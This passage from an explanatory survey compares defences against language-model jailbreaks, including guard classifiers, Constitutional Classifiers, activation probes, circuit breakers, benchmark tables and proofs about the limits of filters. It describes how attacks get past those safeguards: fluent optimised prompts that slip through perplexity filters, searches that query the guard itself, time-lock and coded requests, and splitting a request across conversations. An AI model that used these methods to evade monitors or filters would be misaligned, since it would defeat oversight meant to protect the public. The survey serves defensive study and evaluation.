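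Paraphrasing requires a second model to process every prompt, and it lowered the quality of answers to ordinary instructions by roughly 10–15%. A good paraphrase also keeps the prompt's meaning, so it is unlikely to stop attacks that rely on a persuasive argument or a story.

Retokenisation changes the prompt less, because it keeps the same text and only divides it into smaller tokens, such as "study" and "ing" instead of "studying". When Jain and colleagues split tokens at random, GCG's success rate fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but rose from 70% to 78% on Falcon. The success rate of plain harmful requests also rose on Vicuna, from 6% to 11%. The researchers suspect that models learn to refuse requests in their usual tokens and refuse less reliably when the tokens change.

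SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes several copies of the prompt, alters random characters in each and collects the model's replies. The user gets a refusal if the model refuses most of the copies. If a suffix still works in 30% of altered copies, a majority of eleven independent copies would be jailbroken only about 8% of the time. But if a persuasive prompt still works in 70% of the copies, the vote raises its success rate to about 92%. Voting therefore helps against attacks that the character changes usually break, but it can make attacks that usually survive them more reliable.

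Eleven copies also take about eleven times the computation. Luo and Han tried SmoothLLM with random insertions amounting to 10% of the prompt, but dropped it before testing any attacks because it hurt answer quality too much. Of the four rewriting methods they kept, the one that hurt quality most lowered it by 16.3%.

### Reminding the model of its rules

A safety reminder is a few sentences, usually in the system prompt, telling the model to answer responsibly and refuse harmful requests. It adds little computation and works on closed models. In Luo and Han's tests, a reminder cut the success of five attacks by 18.1% on average, and showing the model ten sample refusals cut it by 12.1%. Using both, with the samples first, cut it by 30.5%.

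The averages hide large differences between attacks. On GPT-3.5, the reminder reduced DSN's success rate from 94% to 3%, but ReNeLLM's only from 95% to 94%. ReNeLLM has a language model reword the request and place it inside another task, such as completing a piece of code. The reminder presumably helps little if the model doesn't recognise the request as harmful. The reminder also lowered the quality of ordinary answers by 6.7%.

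A fixed reminder can't mention attacks that nobody has thought of yet. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026) describes a system that adds new reminders after attacks succeed. A judge model checks each reply for a successful jailbreak. If it finds one, the system writes a rule about the disguise, leaving out the topic. For example, if a user got a model to reveal a novel's murderer by nesting one character's story inside another's, the new rule would cover nested stories in general. The system labels each later prompt by its disguise and adds up to two matching rules to the model's instructions.

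Hu and Hooi report that this system substantially reduces attack success without increasing false refusals as the rules accumulate. But it can learn from a new kind of attack only after one succeeds and the judge detects it. Every prompt also takes three model calls plus the judge's check.

### Can training make refusals sturdier?

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to resist. This works well for image classifiers, where making an attack takes only a few steps. Building one GCG suffix can take hours, so Jain and colleagues instead used harmful prompts written by people, paired with refusals. GCG still succeeded 95–96% of the time. When they also trained the model away from harmful replies, it repeated a single token. Later attempts did better by training on material closer to the attack. Qi and colleagues used replies that begin harmfully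 and then turn to refusal, and Samvelyan and colleagues used evolved prompts.

Ordinary safety data seems to stop some attacks much better than others. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the harmful requests in HarmBench. The success rate of GPTFuzzer's templates fell from 87.5% to 6%, and that of Best-of-N fell from 20% to 4%. PAIR's rate barely changed, from 51% to 50%, and AutoDAN-Turbo's rose from 52% to 64%. The pattern was less clear on Mistral-7B, where PAIR's rate fell from 96% to 44%. Averaged over both models and all 13 attacks, the success rate after fine-tuning was still 32.1%, compared with 19.8% for o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the newer models' advantage doesn't seem to come just from having seen the benchmark.

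Circuit breakers, which Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced in 2024, target the harmful answer instead of the prompt. During training, the developer feeds the model harmful text and pushes its activations away from their normal values, while keeping its activations on harmless text the same. A jailbroken model may then start a harmful answer, but it breaks off or writes nonsense. In principle, this works however the prompt disguises the request. The defence adds almost no computation after training, though Xu and colleagues found a small drop in accuracy on ordinary tasks.

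Deliberative alignment is OpenAI's name for training a model to reason about its safety rules before it answers. Xu and colleagues attacked ten models released between 2023 and 2025, including o1-mini, which OpenAI trained this way. It had the lowest average attack success rate (ASR), at 16.8%, compared with 59.2% for GPT-3.5. LLM-Adaptive never worked on o1-mini and CipherChat worked 0.5% of the time, but ReNeLLM worked 68.5% of the time and the multi-turn attack ActorBreaker 53.0%.

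It is hard to tell how much of this is due to reasoning about rules, because Xu and colleagues also credit extensive testing by outside attackers and several layers of safeguards. They add that stronger reasoning alone doesn't make a model safe, since Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3 both averaged about 62%.

### Monitors on hidden states

A model's activations can contain a signal that a prompt is harmful even when the model complies, and a monitor uses that signal. The Hidden State Guard in Xu and colleagues' tests runs each prompt through a 7-billion-parameter model and uses a classifier to check the resulting activations. If they resemble those of an attack, the guard blocks the prompt before the target model starts to answer.

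Xu and colleagues found that successful jailbreak prompts and harmless prompts lie in clearly separate regions of a deep layer's activations. In an early layer, prompts from different attacks form separate clusters. This explains why a monitor that reads activations can work well on familiar attacks. An attack whose activations resemble those of harmless prompts would be much harder to catch.

### Guard classifiers

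Because a guard classifier is separate from the main model, a prompt that persuades the main model to comply doesn't necessarily affect the guard. An input guard checks the prompt and can save the compute needed to answer it. An output guard checks the reply, often together with the prompt, and doesn't have to recognise a disguised request if the harmful answer is in plain language.

Guards vary in size and in how much they lower answer quality. In Luo and Han's tests, Prompt Guard 2, with 86 million parameters, reduced the success of the five attacks by 54.0% on average and lowered answer quality by 0.8%. WildGuard, with 7 billion parameters, reduced it by 79.9% when applied to prompts but lowered quality by 9.6%. Prompt Guard 2 completely stopped LLM-Adaptive and an attack that forbids refusal phrases, but had no effect on ReNeLLM.

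### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers cover a narrow set of dangers, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a "constitution", a list written in ordinary language of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For a model that must not reveal the ending of a detective novel, the constitution might permit "discussing the setting" and restrict "identifying the murderer".

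A language model without safety training writes harmful and harmless questions and answers, based on a list of allowed and forbidden content. Software then translates and rewords them and wraps some in known jailbreaks. Anthropic trains one classifier on the prompts and another on the replies, along with a large amount of harmless text to limit false alarms. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new examples.

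The output classifier scores the reply at every token. It is trained to predict from each partial reply whether the complete one will be harmful, and the system stops the reply as soon as the score passes a threshold. Users can therefore read an answer as it is generated, without waiting for the classifier to check all of it.

Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 to people who could find a universal jailbreak for a model guarded by prototype classifiers. Over an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got it to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But it refused far too many harmless requests. With a later, more practical version of the classifiers, the model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts on automated tests, compared with 14% without them. This version increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%.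 According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, participants in a bug bounty did find one universal jailbreak for the first-generation system.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that the first design's output classifier could miss a reply's meaning because it never saw the prompt. If a user and a model agree that "the tulip" means the murderer, "the tulip is the doctor" looks innocent on its own. The successor therefore uses an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt.

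The team measured each design by how many high-risk weaknesses outside testers found, meaning attacks that got at least half the usual detail on more than five of eight questions:

| Design | Test queries | Weaknesses found | Cost relative to the first design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | About 0.3 |

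At the first design's rate, testers would have found about four weaknesses in 226,000 queries. They found two, which is only weak evidence of an improvement. The evidence for the two-stage version is stronger, because testers found five weaknesses when they would have found about eleven at the first design's rate, although the questions and rewards had changed between the tests.

In the two-stage version, a small classifier reads everything and passes only the suspicious exchanges, about 10% of traffic, to a larger one, which saves money. Many false alarms are acceptable from the small classifier because they lead to a second check instead of a refusal. The conference version of *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a refusal rate of 0.036% for this system.

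The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe on the activations of the model that is writing the reply. At each token, the probe computes

σ(w · h + b),

where h is the activations and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The model has already computed h, so the probe costs almost nothing. During training, the team averages the values of w · h + b over a run of tokens, so that one odd word doesn't mark a whole reply as harmful. Suspicious exchanges then go to a combination of a probe and a separate classifier. The two seem to make different mistakes, and together they outperform either one.

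This system uses a fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier, or about 1% extra if the original overhead of 23.7% is a fair starting point. It flagged 0.05% of exchanges in real traffic. In 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight questions that were as detailed as an unguarded model's. However, Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

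### Thirteen attacks against five defences

Most of these figures come from different tests. In Security Cube, published in May 2026, Xu and colleagues compared defences directly by running 13 attacks on two open models, with one defence at a time. They tested a safety reminder, LlamaGuard as a prompt filter, Hidden State Guard, a circuit breaker and Aligner, a model that rewrites the target's replies to make them safer.

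The table shows the defence success rate in per cent, first for Mistral-7B and then for Llama-3-8B. DrAttack splits a request into harmless-looking pieces. "Persuasion" is the method of Zeng and colleagues.

| Attack | Reminder | LlamaGuard | Hidden State Guard | Aligner | Circuit breaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | 16 / 96 | 99 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 98 / 99 | 90 / 90 |
| CipherChat | 55 / 100 | 90 / 22 | 100 / 100 | 57 / 0 | 60 / 100 |
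| FlipAttack | 0 / 90 | 96 / 95 | 100 / 100 | 39 / 5 | 71 / 77 |
| CodeAttack | 61 / 93 | 96 / 93 | 100 / 100 | 58 / 31 | 80 / 29 |
| MultiJail | 78 / 95 | 87 / 72 | 20 / 49 | 34 / 51 | 86 / 78 |
| Persuasion | 1 / 94 | 33 / 36 | 100 / 100 | 2 / 33 | 68 / 96 |
| ReNeLLM | 37 / 79 | 59 / 27 | 99 / 100 | 32 / 58 | 69 / 61 |
| DrAttack | 0 / 100 | 56 / 67 | 100 / 100 | 33 / 9 | 23 / 97 |
| ActorBreaker | 15 / 62 | 21 / 52 | 32 / 46 | 65 / 2 | 63 / 24 |
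| PAIR | 15 / 78 | 25 / 0 | 96 / 97 | 12 / 15 | 47 / 76 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 53 / 99 | 31 / 0 | 99 / 100 | 25 / 61 | 83 / 90 |
| GPTFuzzer | 70 / 93 | 98 / 96 | 99 / 100 | 85 / 72 | 97 / 87 |
| Best-of-N | 1 / 100 | 98 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 47 / 73 | 94 / 91 |
| Extra delay | 1.4 s | 0.8 s | 3.2 s | 29.7 s | 0.2 s |

LlamaGuard stopped 99–100% of LLM-Adaptive attacks, but only 25% of PAIR attacks on Mistral and none on Llama. It stopped nearly all GPTFuzzer attacks, even though GPTFuzzer, like PAIR, searches for prompts. This is probably because GPTFuzzer varies well-known jailbreak templates, which are easy to recognise, whereas PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo write new prose that can pass for an ordinary request.

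Hidden State Guard stopped at least 96% of attempts with every attack except ActorBreaker, which spreads a request over a conversation, and MultiJail, which translates it. In a multi-turn attack, each question may look harmless by itself. Harmful prompts in rare languages produce a much weaker refusal signal inside a model, so Hidden State Guard may have little to detect. LlamaGuard handled MultiJail fairly well, so using both guards might stop translated requests, but neither did well against multi-turn attacks.

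The reminder averaged 91% on Llama and 31% on Mistral. Xu and colleagues think this is because Mistral had weaker safety training for the reminder to reinforce. In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences and concluded that heuristic attacks can succeed often but are easy to mitigate. That fits the Llama results much better than the Mistral results.

These scores call for some caution. Both models are small and old (2023 and 2024). Some percentages are also based on few successful attacks. Without any defence, CipherChat worked on only about 41 of 200 requests on Llama, so LlamaGuard's 22% means it stopped nine of them. Nobody redesigned the attacks to get past the defences, which matters most for the nearly perfect scores.

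Xu and colleagues report almost no loss of usefulness from Hidden State Guard, but they measured this with tasks such as logic, arithmetic and questions about American football, which a monitor is unlikely to flag as attacks. A nurse's question about a dangerous dose would be a harder test.

### Do defences work better together?

Real products can use several defences at once. Luo and Han's CASCADE study, published in September 2026, tested combinations of 15 defences at three stages: guards on the prompt, changes to the prompt and guards on the reply. It first compared 19 single-prompt attacks and kept five strong ones. The study allowed each attack between 5 and 80 tries per request and counted it as successful if any try worked.

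ReNeLLM and SequentialBreak, which hides a request among a series of harmless ones, were the hardest to stop. The table shows their success rates on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, with the average reduction over all five attacks:

| Defences | SequentialBreak | ReNeLLM | Average reduction | Change in answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% / 100% | 91% / 95% | – | – |
| Two input guards | 19% / 21% | 48% / 50% | 82.3% | −7.0% |
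| Two output guards | 56% / 55% | 11% / 9% | 83.7% | −7.4% |
| Both pairs | 20% / 16% | 4% / 4% | 94.6% | −7.8% |
| Both pairs, a reminder and a third output guard | 5% / 6% | 5% / 7% | 97.4% | −9.2% |

The two pairs of guards have nearly the same average but different weaknesses. ReNeLLM disguises the request well, so input guards often miss it, but the harm is visible in the answer. With SequentialBreak, the harmful answer may be a small part of a long and mostly harmless reply, which would explain why output guards do worse. Combining input and output guards helps because each pair catches much of what the other misses, but on Vicuna, adding the output guards made no difference against SequentialBreak.

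Using both pairs added about half a second to each reply, and the largest combination added 2.2 seconds. Both setups require guards totalling 35 to 43 billion parameters. For anyone short of memory, Luo and Han recommend running just Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard on the prompt. Together they have 7.1 billion parameters, and they cut the five attacks by 86.7% with no added delay.

The recommendations mostly held on two newer models, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with 200 different requests. The largest combination stopped every attack on GPT-5.4 mini and cut success on Gemini by 96.3%, although SequentialBreak still worked on Gemini 16.5% of the time. With both pairs of guards, the average reduction on GPT-5.4 mini was 92.3%. DSN had worked on only four requests without the guards and still worked on one with them, which counted as a reduction of just 75%. The light combination left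 more serious gaps, since ReNeLLM still succeeded 57% of the time on Gemini.

The larger combinations wrongly refused 7–8% of 250 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, such as a question about a fictional character's credit card. The light combination refused 1.2%. Neither model refused any of them without the guards. But the light combination lowered general answer quality more, by 10.1% on Gemini, so a developer who checked only one of these measures could choose the wrong system.

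Luo and Han left out conversations. They also left out the strongest closed models, because their built-in safeguards had stopped nearly all the attacks in pilot runs.

### Matching families to defences

The table below combines these results with those on each attack family. Entries marked "conjecture" are inferred from how the attack and the defence work, not from a direct test. Most of the backdoor row is conjecture, because neither Security Cube nor CASCADE included backdoors. Methods such as BEEAR and Patcher address the separate task of removing a backdoor from the weights.

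| Family | Filtering or rewriting prompts | Reminders and safety training | Hidden-state monitors | Guard classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix optimisation | Works well on plain suffixes, which look like gibberish and depend on exact tokens. A long template can hide them from a filter | Helps partly. Deeper training makes a forced opening less useful | Worked on the one optimised attack in Security Cube | Works well, because the harmful request usually stays readable |
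| Ciphers and codes | May catch odd-looking text, but would also flag harmless code (conjecture) | Works for codes that training covered and often fails for new ones | Worked on all three attacks tested, perhaps because the format itself stands out | Mixed. The guard has to decode the text or see the prompt beside the reply |
| Rare languages | Translating prompts into English first might help (conjecture) | Works better once training includes the language | Weak, probably because the harm signal is faint in these languages | Fairly good, if the guard knows the language |
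| Role-play and persuasion | Fails, because the text is fluent and its meaning survives rewriting | Depends heavily on how well the model already refuses | Worked on single prompts | Input guards miss well-disguised requests. Output guards can catch the answer |
| Gradual escalation | Fails, because every message is ordinary prose (conjecture) | Mixed. Safety data contains few long conversations | Weak, because each question can look harmless | Weak on separate messages. A guard that reads the whole conversation should do better (conjecture) |
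| Evolutionary search | Fails when the search produces fluent prompts | Stops prompts like those in training, but a new search finds others | Worked on searches that ignored the monitor | Catches variations on known templates and misses freshly written prose |
| Backdoors | A filter catches only strange triggers. Paraphrasing might delete the trigger (conjecture) | Reminders probably fail. Retraining removes some backdoors and leaves others | Possible, because triggers shift the model's internal state, but results vary with the backdoor | Should work, because a separate guard doesn't contain the backdoor (conjecture) |

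## Do defences hold against attackers who adapt to them?

Most of these defences have been tested only against earlier attacks designed for other targets. A real attacker blocked by a defence will change the attack until it works or takes too much effort. Most published defences have failed against attackers who adapt in this way. The safeguards on the best-defended commercial models have held up better, though testers have broken many of those too.

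### Why does a defence look stronger against old attacks?

Suppose a guard blocks 19 of 20 known jailbreaks. A test that runs all 20 equally often gives an ASR of 5%. An attacker can try each one, find the one that works and use only that, which might bring the ASR close to 100% without any new idea. The test measures an average, but the risk depends on the best attack that someone can find:

reported ASR = average over the attacks tested

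worst-case ASR = maximum over the attacks an attacker can build

The gap is often larger in practice because designers usually know the listed attacks while they build the defence. They train it on those attacks or adjust it until the attacks fail, so the final test gives little evidence of how it handles others. For example, the Llama 2 model that Samvelyan and colleagues retrained resisted prompts from old searches far better than prompts from a new one.

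Variants of simple, known attacks had earlier kept breaking published defences for image classifiers, and researchers learned to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. LLM-Adaptive applied this approach to jailbreaks in 2024, tailoring the attack to each model using whatever information was available, such as token probabilities or details of the training. By 2026, Security Cube and CASCADE were running it as a ready-made attack. LlamaGuard's near-perfect score against LLM-Adaptive shows that it recognises those prompts, but not that it would withstand new ones tailored to it.

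### What happened when researchers tailored attacks to twelve defences?

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The team used four types of attack: gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search with a language model as the mutator, and attacks written by people. For each defence, they chose the types they thought most likely to work. They checked successes by hand because automated attacks sometimes scored well without achieving their goal.

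Only two of the defences, circuit breakers and RPO, target jailbreaks. The other ten target prompt injection. RPO adds a safety prompt that a program has optimised against known attacks.

| Defence | Target | Approach | Success of the tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Jailbreaks | Safety prompt | 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Jailbreaks | Training | 100% |
| Spotlighting; Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt injection | Extra instructions | Over 95% each |
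| StruQ | Prompt injection | Training | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Prompt injection | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI; PromptGuard; Model Armor | Prompt injection | Separate detector | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Prompt injection | Separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Prompt injection | Hidden test | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Prompt injection | Hidden test | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

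Static attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign. Circuit breakers also did better against static jailbreak attacks, stopping roughly three-quarters of them in Security Cube but none of the adaptive ones here, though the two tests used different set-ups.

People were the most effective attackers. More than 500 took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every challenge. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 69% for evolutionary search. This compares hundreds of people with one program, so it doesn't show that a typical person would do better than the program.

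These results show that the defences can be broken, but not how hard that would be for an ordinary attacker. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attacks a lot of computation. The reinforcement learning attack on the two jailbreak defences used the target's token probabilities, which a chat user can't see, and a closed attacking model with no safety training. The search attack on the detectors could use each detector's confidence. The researchers still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers. Tailoring attacks may be getting easier, since the AI agents in *Claudini* wrote and tuned their own attack programs.

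Hidden State Guard, which did so well against ready-made attacks, wasn't among the 12.

### How did attackers get past perplexity filters?

Perplexity filters catch GCG's suffixes because the text looks random, so attackers adapted by searching for text that looks normal. AutoDAN did this in 2023 by starting from a handwritten prompt. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026) instead changes how a GCG-style search chooses its candidates.

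GCD takes suggested words from a diffusion language model, which can fill in blanks anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right, so the words tend to fit their surroundings. It keeps the candidates that make the target model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing, with a penalty for high perplexity. GCD writes a whole prompt of 80 tokens, whereas GCG adds a suffix to the attacker's own words.

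The researchers tested it on 48 harmful requests. Their filter rejected any prompt with a higher perplexity than 90% of ordinary user requests.

| Target | GCG | GCG with filter | GCD | GCD with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 0% | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.8% | 0% | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.1% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.2% | 0% | 70.8% | 70.8% |

On Llama 3 8B, GCD's prompts had an average perplexity of 78, well below the filter's threshold of 378. Lowering the threshold would block more ordinary requests, and the filter already blocks one in ten. Without the perplexity penalty, GCD's average perplexity rose to 949 and its success rate against the filter fell to 16.7%.

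Earlier attacks that used fluent prompts succeeded less often on the harder targets. AutoDAN's prompts also passed the filter, and they worked on over 90% of requests to Qwen and Mistral, but on none to either Llama model. GCD avoids most of that loss, but it needs a 7-billion-parameter helper model and a high-end GPU. Attacks took 5 to 37 minutes on average, depending on the target. GCD doesn't need the target's weights, but it needs token probabilities, so it can't run directly against a service that withholds them.

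Turbal and colleagues then added a second defence, Llama Guard, which blocked all of GCD's usual prompts for Llama 3 8B. When the attacker could query Llama Guard freely and the search also took its output into account, 87.5% of attacks succeeded, and the average time rose from 16 to 27 minutes.

The comparison with GCG is somewhat unfair. The targets were compressed copies of the models, and GCG did better on the uncompressed Llama 3 8B, at 25%. GCD also chose its final prompt from at least eight candidates using other models. All four targets are older open-weight models, and the researchers didn't test whether the prompts transfer to closed ones.

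### Have deployed safeguards done better?

Public challenges and government tests are more realistic than testing a defence against a fixed list of attacks, because skilled people adapt as they go. Testers found universal jailbreaks for earlier versions of Anthropic's classifiers but not for the newest version. Government testers, who had broken every earlier model they tried, found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.

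These results look much better than those for the 12 published defences, partly because a universal jailbreak is harder to find than a separate prompt for each request. Deployed safeguards, unlike published defences, also change between tests.

Attackers can jailbreak some deployed models without adapting to their defences. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, some building blocks of the cheap universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came from public forums and code repositories findable in about fifteen minutes. FAR.AI says other developers already use defences against every class of attack that worked. It has therefore published a minimum standard based on those defences, but says passing wouldn't certify a model as secure.

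### Can a prompt always bring back what training suppressed?

Some researchers argue that no defence of a certain kind can ever be complete. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, make this argument about safety training. They assume that:

1. The model's output is a mixture of well-behaved and badly behaved text, and the bad part has some weight α above zero.
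2. The two parts differ enough that each badly behaved sentence in a prompt is evidence, of average strength at least β, that the bad part is writing.
3. The bad part keeps behaving badly whatever the prompt.
4. The weights are fixed, and the prompt can be as long as the attacker needs.

It follows that some prompt makes the model behave almost as badly as its bad part, to within a margin ε. The number of sentences needed is at most about

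n = (1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4).

If α is one in a million, β is 2 and ε is 0.1, then n is about 9. If training makes the bad part a thousand times rarer, the attacker needs only three or four more sentences, because α appears inside a logarithm.

The theory also implies that a safety prompt forces the attacker to write a longer prompt but doesn't prevent the attack. In a conversation, the model's own refusals force the attacker to write more, because they count as evidence for the good part. Deleting those refusals, as Crescendo's program does, would avoid the extra writing.

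Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B Chat and found that a few sentences were enough to make it express disagreeable views. But they used a separately trained model to stand in for the bad part, and disagreeable views are much easier to produce than dangerous instructions that work.

The assumption about α is true in a narrow sense, because these models give every possible token some probability, but that doesn't mean they contain a coherent bad part that will keep behaving badly. Qi and colleagues trained a model to break off harmful replies, which directly weakens the assumption that bad behaviour continues. However, long prompts are normal in current products, and many-shot jailbreaking resembles the attack in the proof. The theorem doesn't cover guard classifiers, which might easily detect a prompt full of badly behaved sentences.

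### Can a filter recognise every harmful answer?

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues similarly that a filter that sees only the model's answer can't be certain of blocking every harmful answer unless it blocks everything. The argument assumes that the model can apply any reversible code to its answer, that the user may know how to undo it, and that a coded harmful answer is as harmful as a plain one. For example, "It may rain later" could be code for "The doctor is the murderer". A filter that doesn't know the code can't rule out a hidden harmful meaning in any sentence.

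Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their proof about coded answers doesn't cover filters that read both the prompt and the answer, as Anthropic's exchange classifiers do. If the user has to explain the code in the prompt, such a filter can see the explanation. A smaller limitation is that real models make mistakes with difficult codes, although tools such as code interpreters help them.

They describe another attack that does apply to such filters. The user splits a forbidden request into harmless parts, asks for each in a separate conversation and puts the answers together. In the extreme case, the filter allows only the answers "yes" and "no". Five yes-or-no questions are enough to identify a letter of the alphabet, so thirty would reveal a murderer's six-letter name, even though no single answer reveals much. For most harmful tasks, though, the user would have to know how the parts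 fit together, and someone who knows that may not need much help.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that if a model can produce any finite text, a perfect filter exists exactly when some algorithm can always decide whether an output breaks the policy. Such an algorithm exists for a list of banned phrases, but not for a rule against programs that do something harmful when run, because no algorithm can predict what every program will do. For a policy like this, a filter that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

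This result is less serious than it sounds, because those outputs could be strings that nobody would ever ask for, and the proof sets no minimum for the average error rate. Real outputs also have a maximum length, which makes a perfect filter possible in principle, if not in practice. Amer and colleagues recommend that policies state an acceptable error rate for a given kind of use and attacker. For AI agents, they favour checking each action as it happens over judging a program in advance. For example, a monitor can reliably stop an agent from sending any email without having to determine the reason for sending it.

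### What if the filter is weaker than the model?

Even where a perfect filter exists, it may need too much computation. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography to show this for prompt filters. Their argument needs four premises:

1. The filter does much less computation than the model.
2. The filter can't see the model's weights or activations.
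3. Time-lock puzzles exist. These are messages that anyone can lock quickly but that take a long computation to open.
4. The model will open such a puzzle and follow the instructions inside.

An attacker can hide a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't, and build an ordinary-looking prompt around it. The filter can't tell this prompt from a harmless one.

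The premise about computation fits many products, because a guard as large as the main model would be slow and expensive. In a later version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) point out that Llama Guard 4 has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. The premise about access fits a separate guard but not the probes in Anthropic's newest system, which read the model's activations. Cryptographers widely assume that time-lock puzzles exist.

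The proof's weakest premise is that the model will solve the puzzle and follow the prompt hidden in it. The proof constructs a model that does this, but the researchers concede that its behaviour may seem contrived. Ordinary ciphers are a rough real-world equivalent of the puzzle. In the later version's experiments, Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of jailbreak prompts in plain text and 66–88% of the same prompts in various codes. A prompt that passes the guard still has to work on the model, and the researchers gave only two examples of this with a leading model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

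They also prove a limit on filters that check the model's answer, which holds even if the filter does more computation than the model. The limit applies only when harm is very hard to recognise, as in a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. Instructions for a weapon are usually easier to recognise, so the limit matters less for the dangers that current classifiers mainly target.

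### How can a defender make attacks too expensive?

None of these proofs establishes how much effort or resources a successful attack requires. An imperfect defence can still be worthwhile if breaking it takes more than most attackers can manage. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating harmful output as a security problem, with access controls and monitoring of users, instead of relying on a better filter.

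Suppose a product has three independent layers of defence, and each lets through one harmful prompt in a hundred. A random harmful prompt then has a one-in-a-million chance of passing all three. But if an attacker can tell which layer blocked a prompt, and can find a way past each layer separately and combine the methods, about 300 tries may be enough. A provider can make this harder by giving the same refusal whichever layer blocked the prompt. The layers also need different weaknesses, as CASCADE's input and output guards had. Simply combining several detectors didn't stop Nasr and colleagues' attacks.

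In **fast patching**, a developer who sees a few examples of a new jailbreak has a language model write variations of them and trains a guard on the result. Hu and Hooi's system similarly makes a new rule from each successful attack that is detected. After Amazon's researchers reported their technique for Fable 5, Anthropic trained a classifier against it within about three weeks. Patching mainly stops people from reusing a jailbreak. It doesn't stop attackers from searching for a new one, and a patch that is too broad will block harmless requests.

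Developers can only patch jailbreaks they know about, and a bug bounty gives people a reason to report them. Anthropic pays for universal jailbreaks, but not every developer's programme covers them. A bounty also won't attract someone who expects to gain more by keeping the method secret.

**Account monitoring.** Most adaptive attacks need many tries, and a provider can close an account that keeps sending suspicious prompts. If each try succeeds with probability p and gets the account closed with probability b, the chance of succeeding before closure is

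p / (p + b).

With p at 0.1% and b at 2%, an attacker succeeds on about 5% of accounts and so needs about 21 accounts on average. If better filters cut p to 0.01%, the attacker needs about 200. Monitoring can also connect harmless-looking questions from separate conversations, which a filter that reads one exchange at a time can't do. Monitoring works less well if accounts are free and anonymous, or if the attacker spreads the work over several providers.

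Providers can also give different users different access, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. This helps honest security testers without making the same answers available to everyone. But each of these measures protects only the models of the provider that uses it.

### Which measures disappear once the weights are public?

Most of these measures depend on the provider running the model. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model privately and try as many prompts as they like.

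| Measure | Model on the provider's servers | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Works until someone finds a jailbreak | The user can remove it with a little fine-tuning |
| Guard classifiers | Screen every exchange | The user can leave them out |
| Hiding token probabilities | Blocks some attacks | Impossible |
| Fast patching | Reaches every user at once | Reaches only people who choose to update |
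| Bug bounties | Lead to fixes for the current model | Help only later versions |
| Account monitoring | Can limit or ban attackers | Impossible |

A company that offers an open-weight model through its own service can still use guards and monitor accounts there. This protects the service from misuse and may stop people who lack the skill or hardware to run the model themselves. It doesn't affect copies that others have downloaded, and the developer can't recall those if someone later finds a serious jailbreak.
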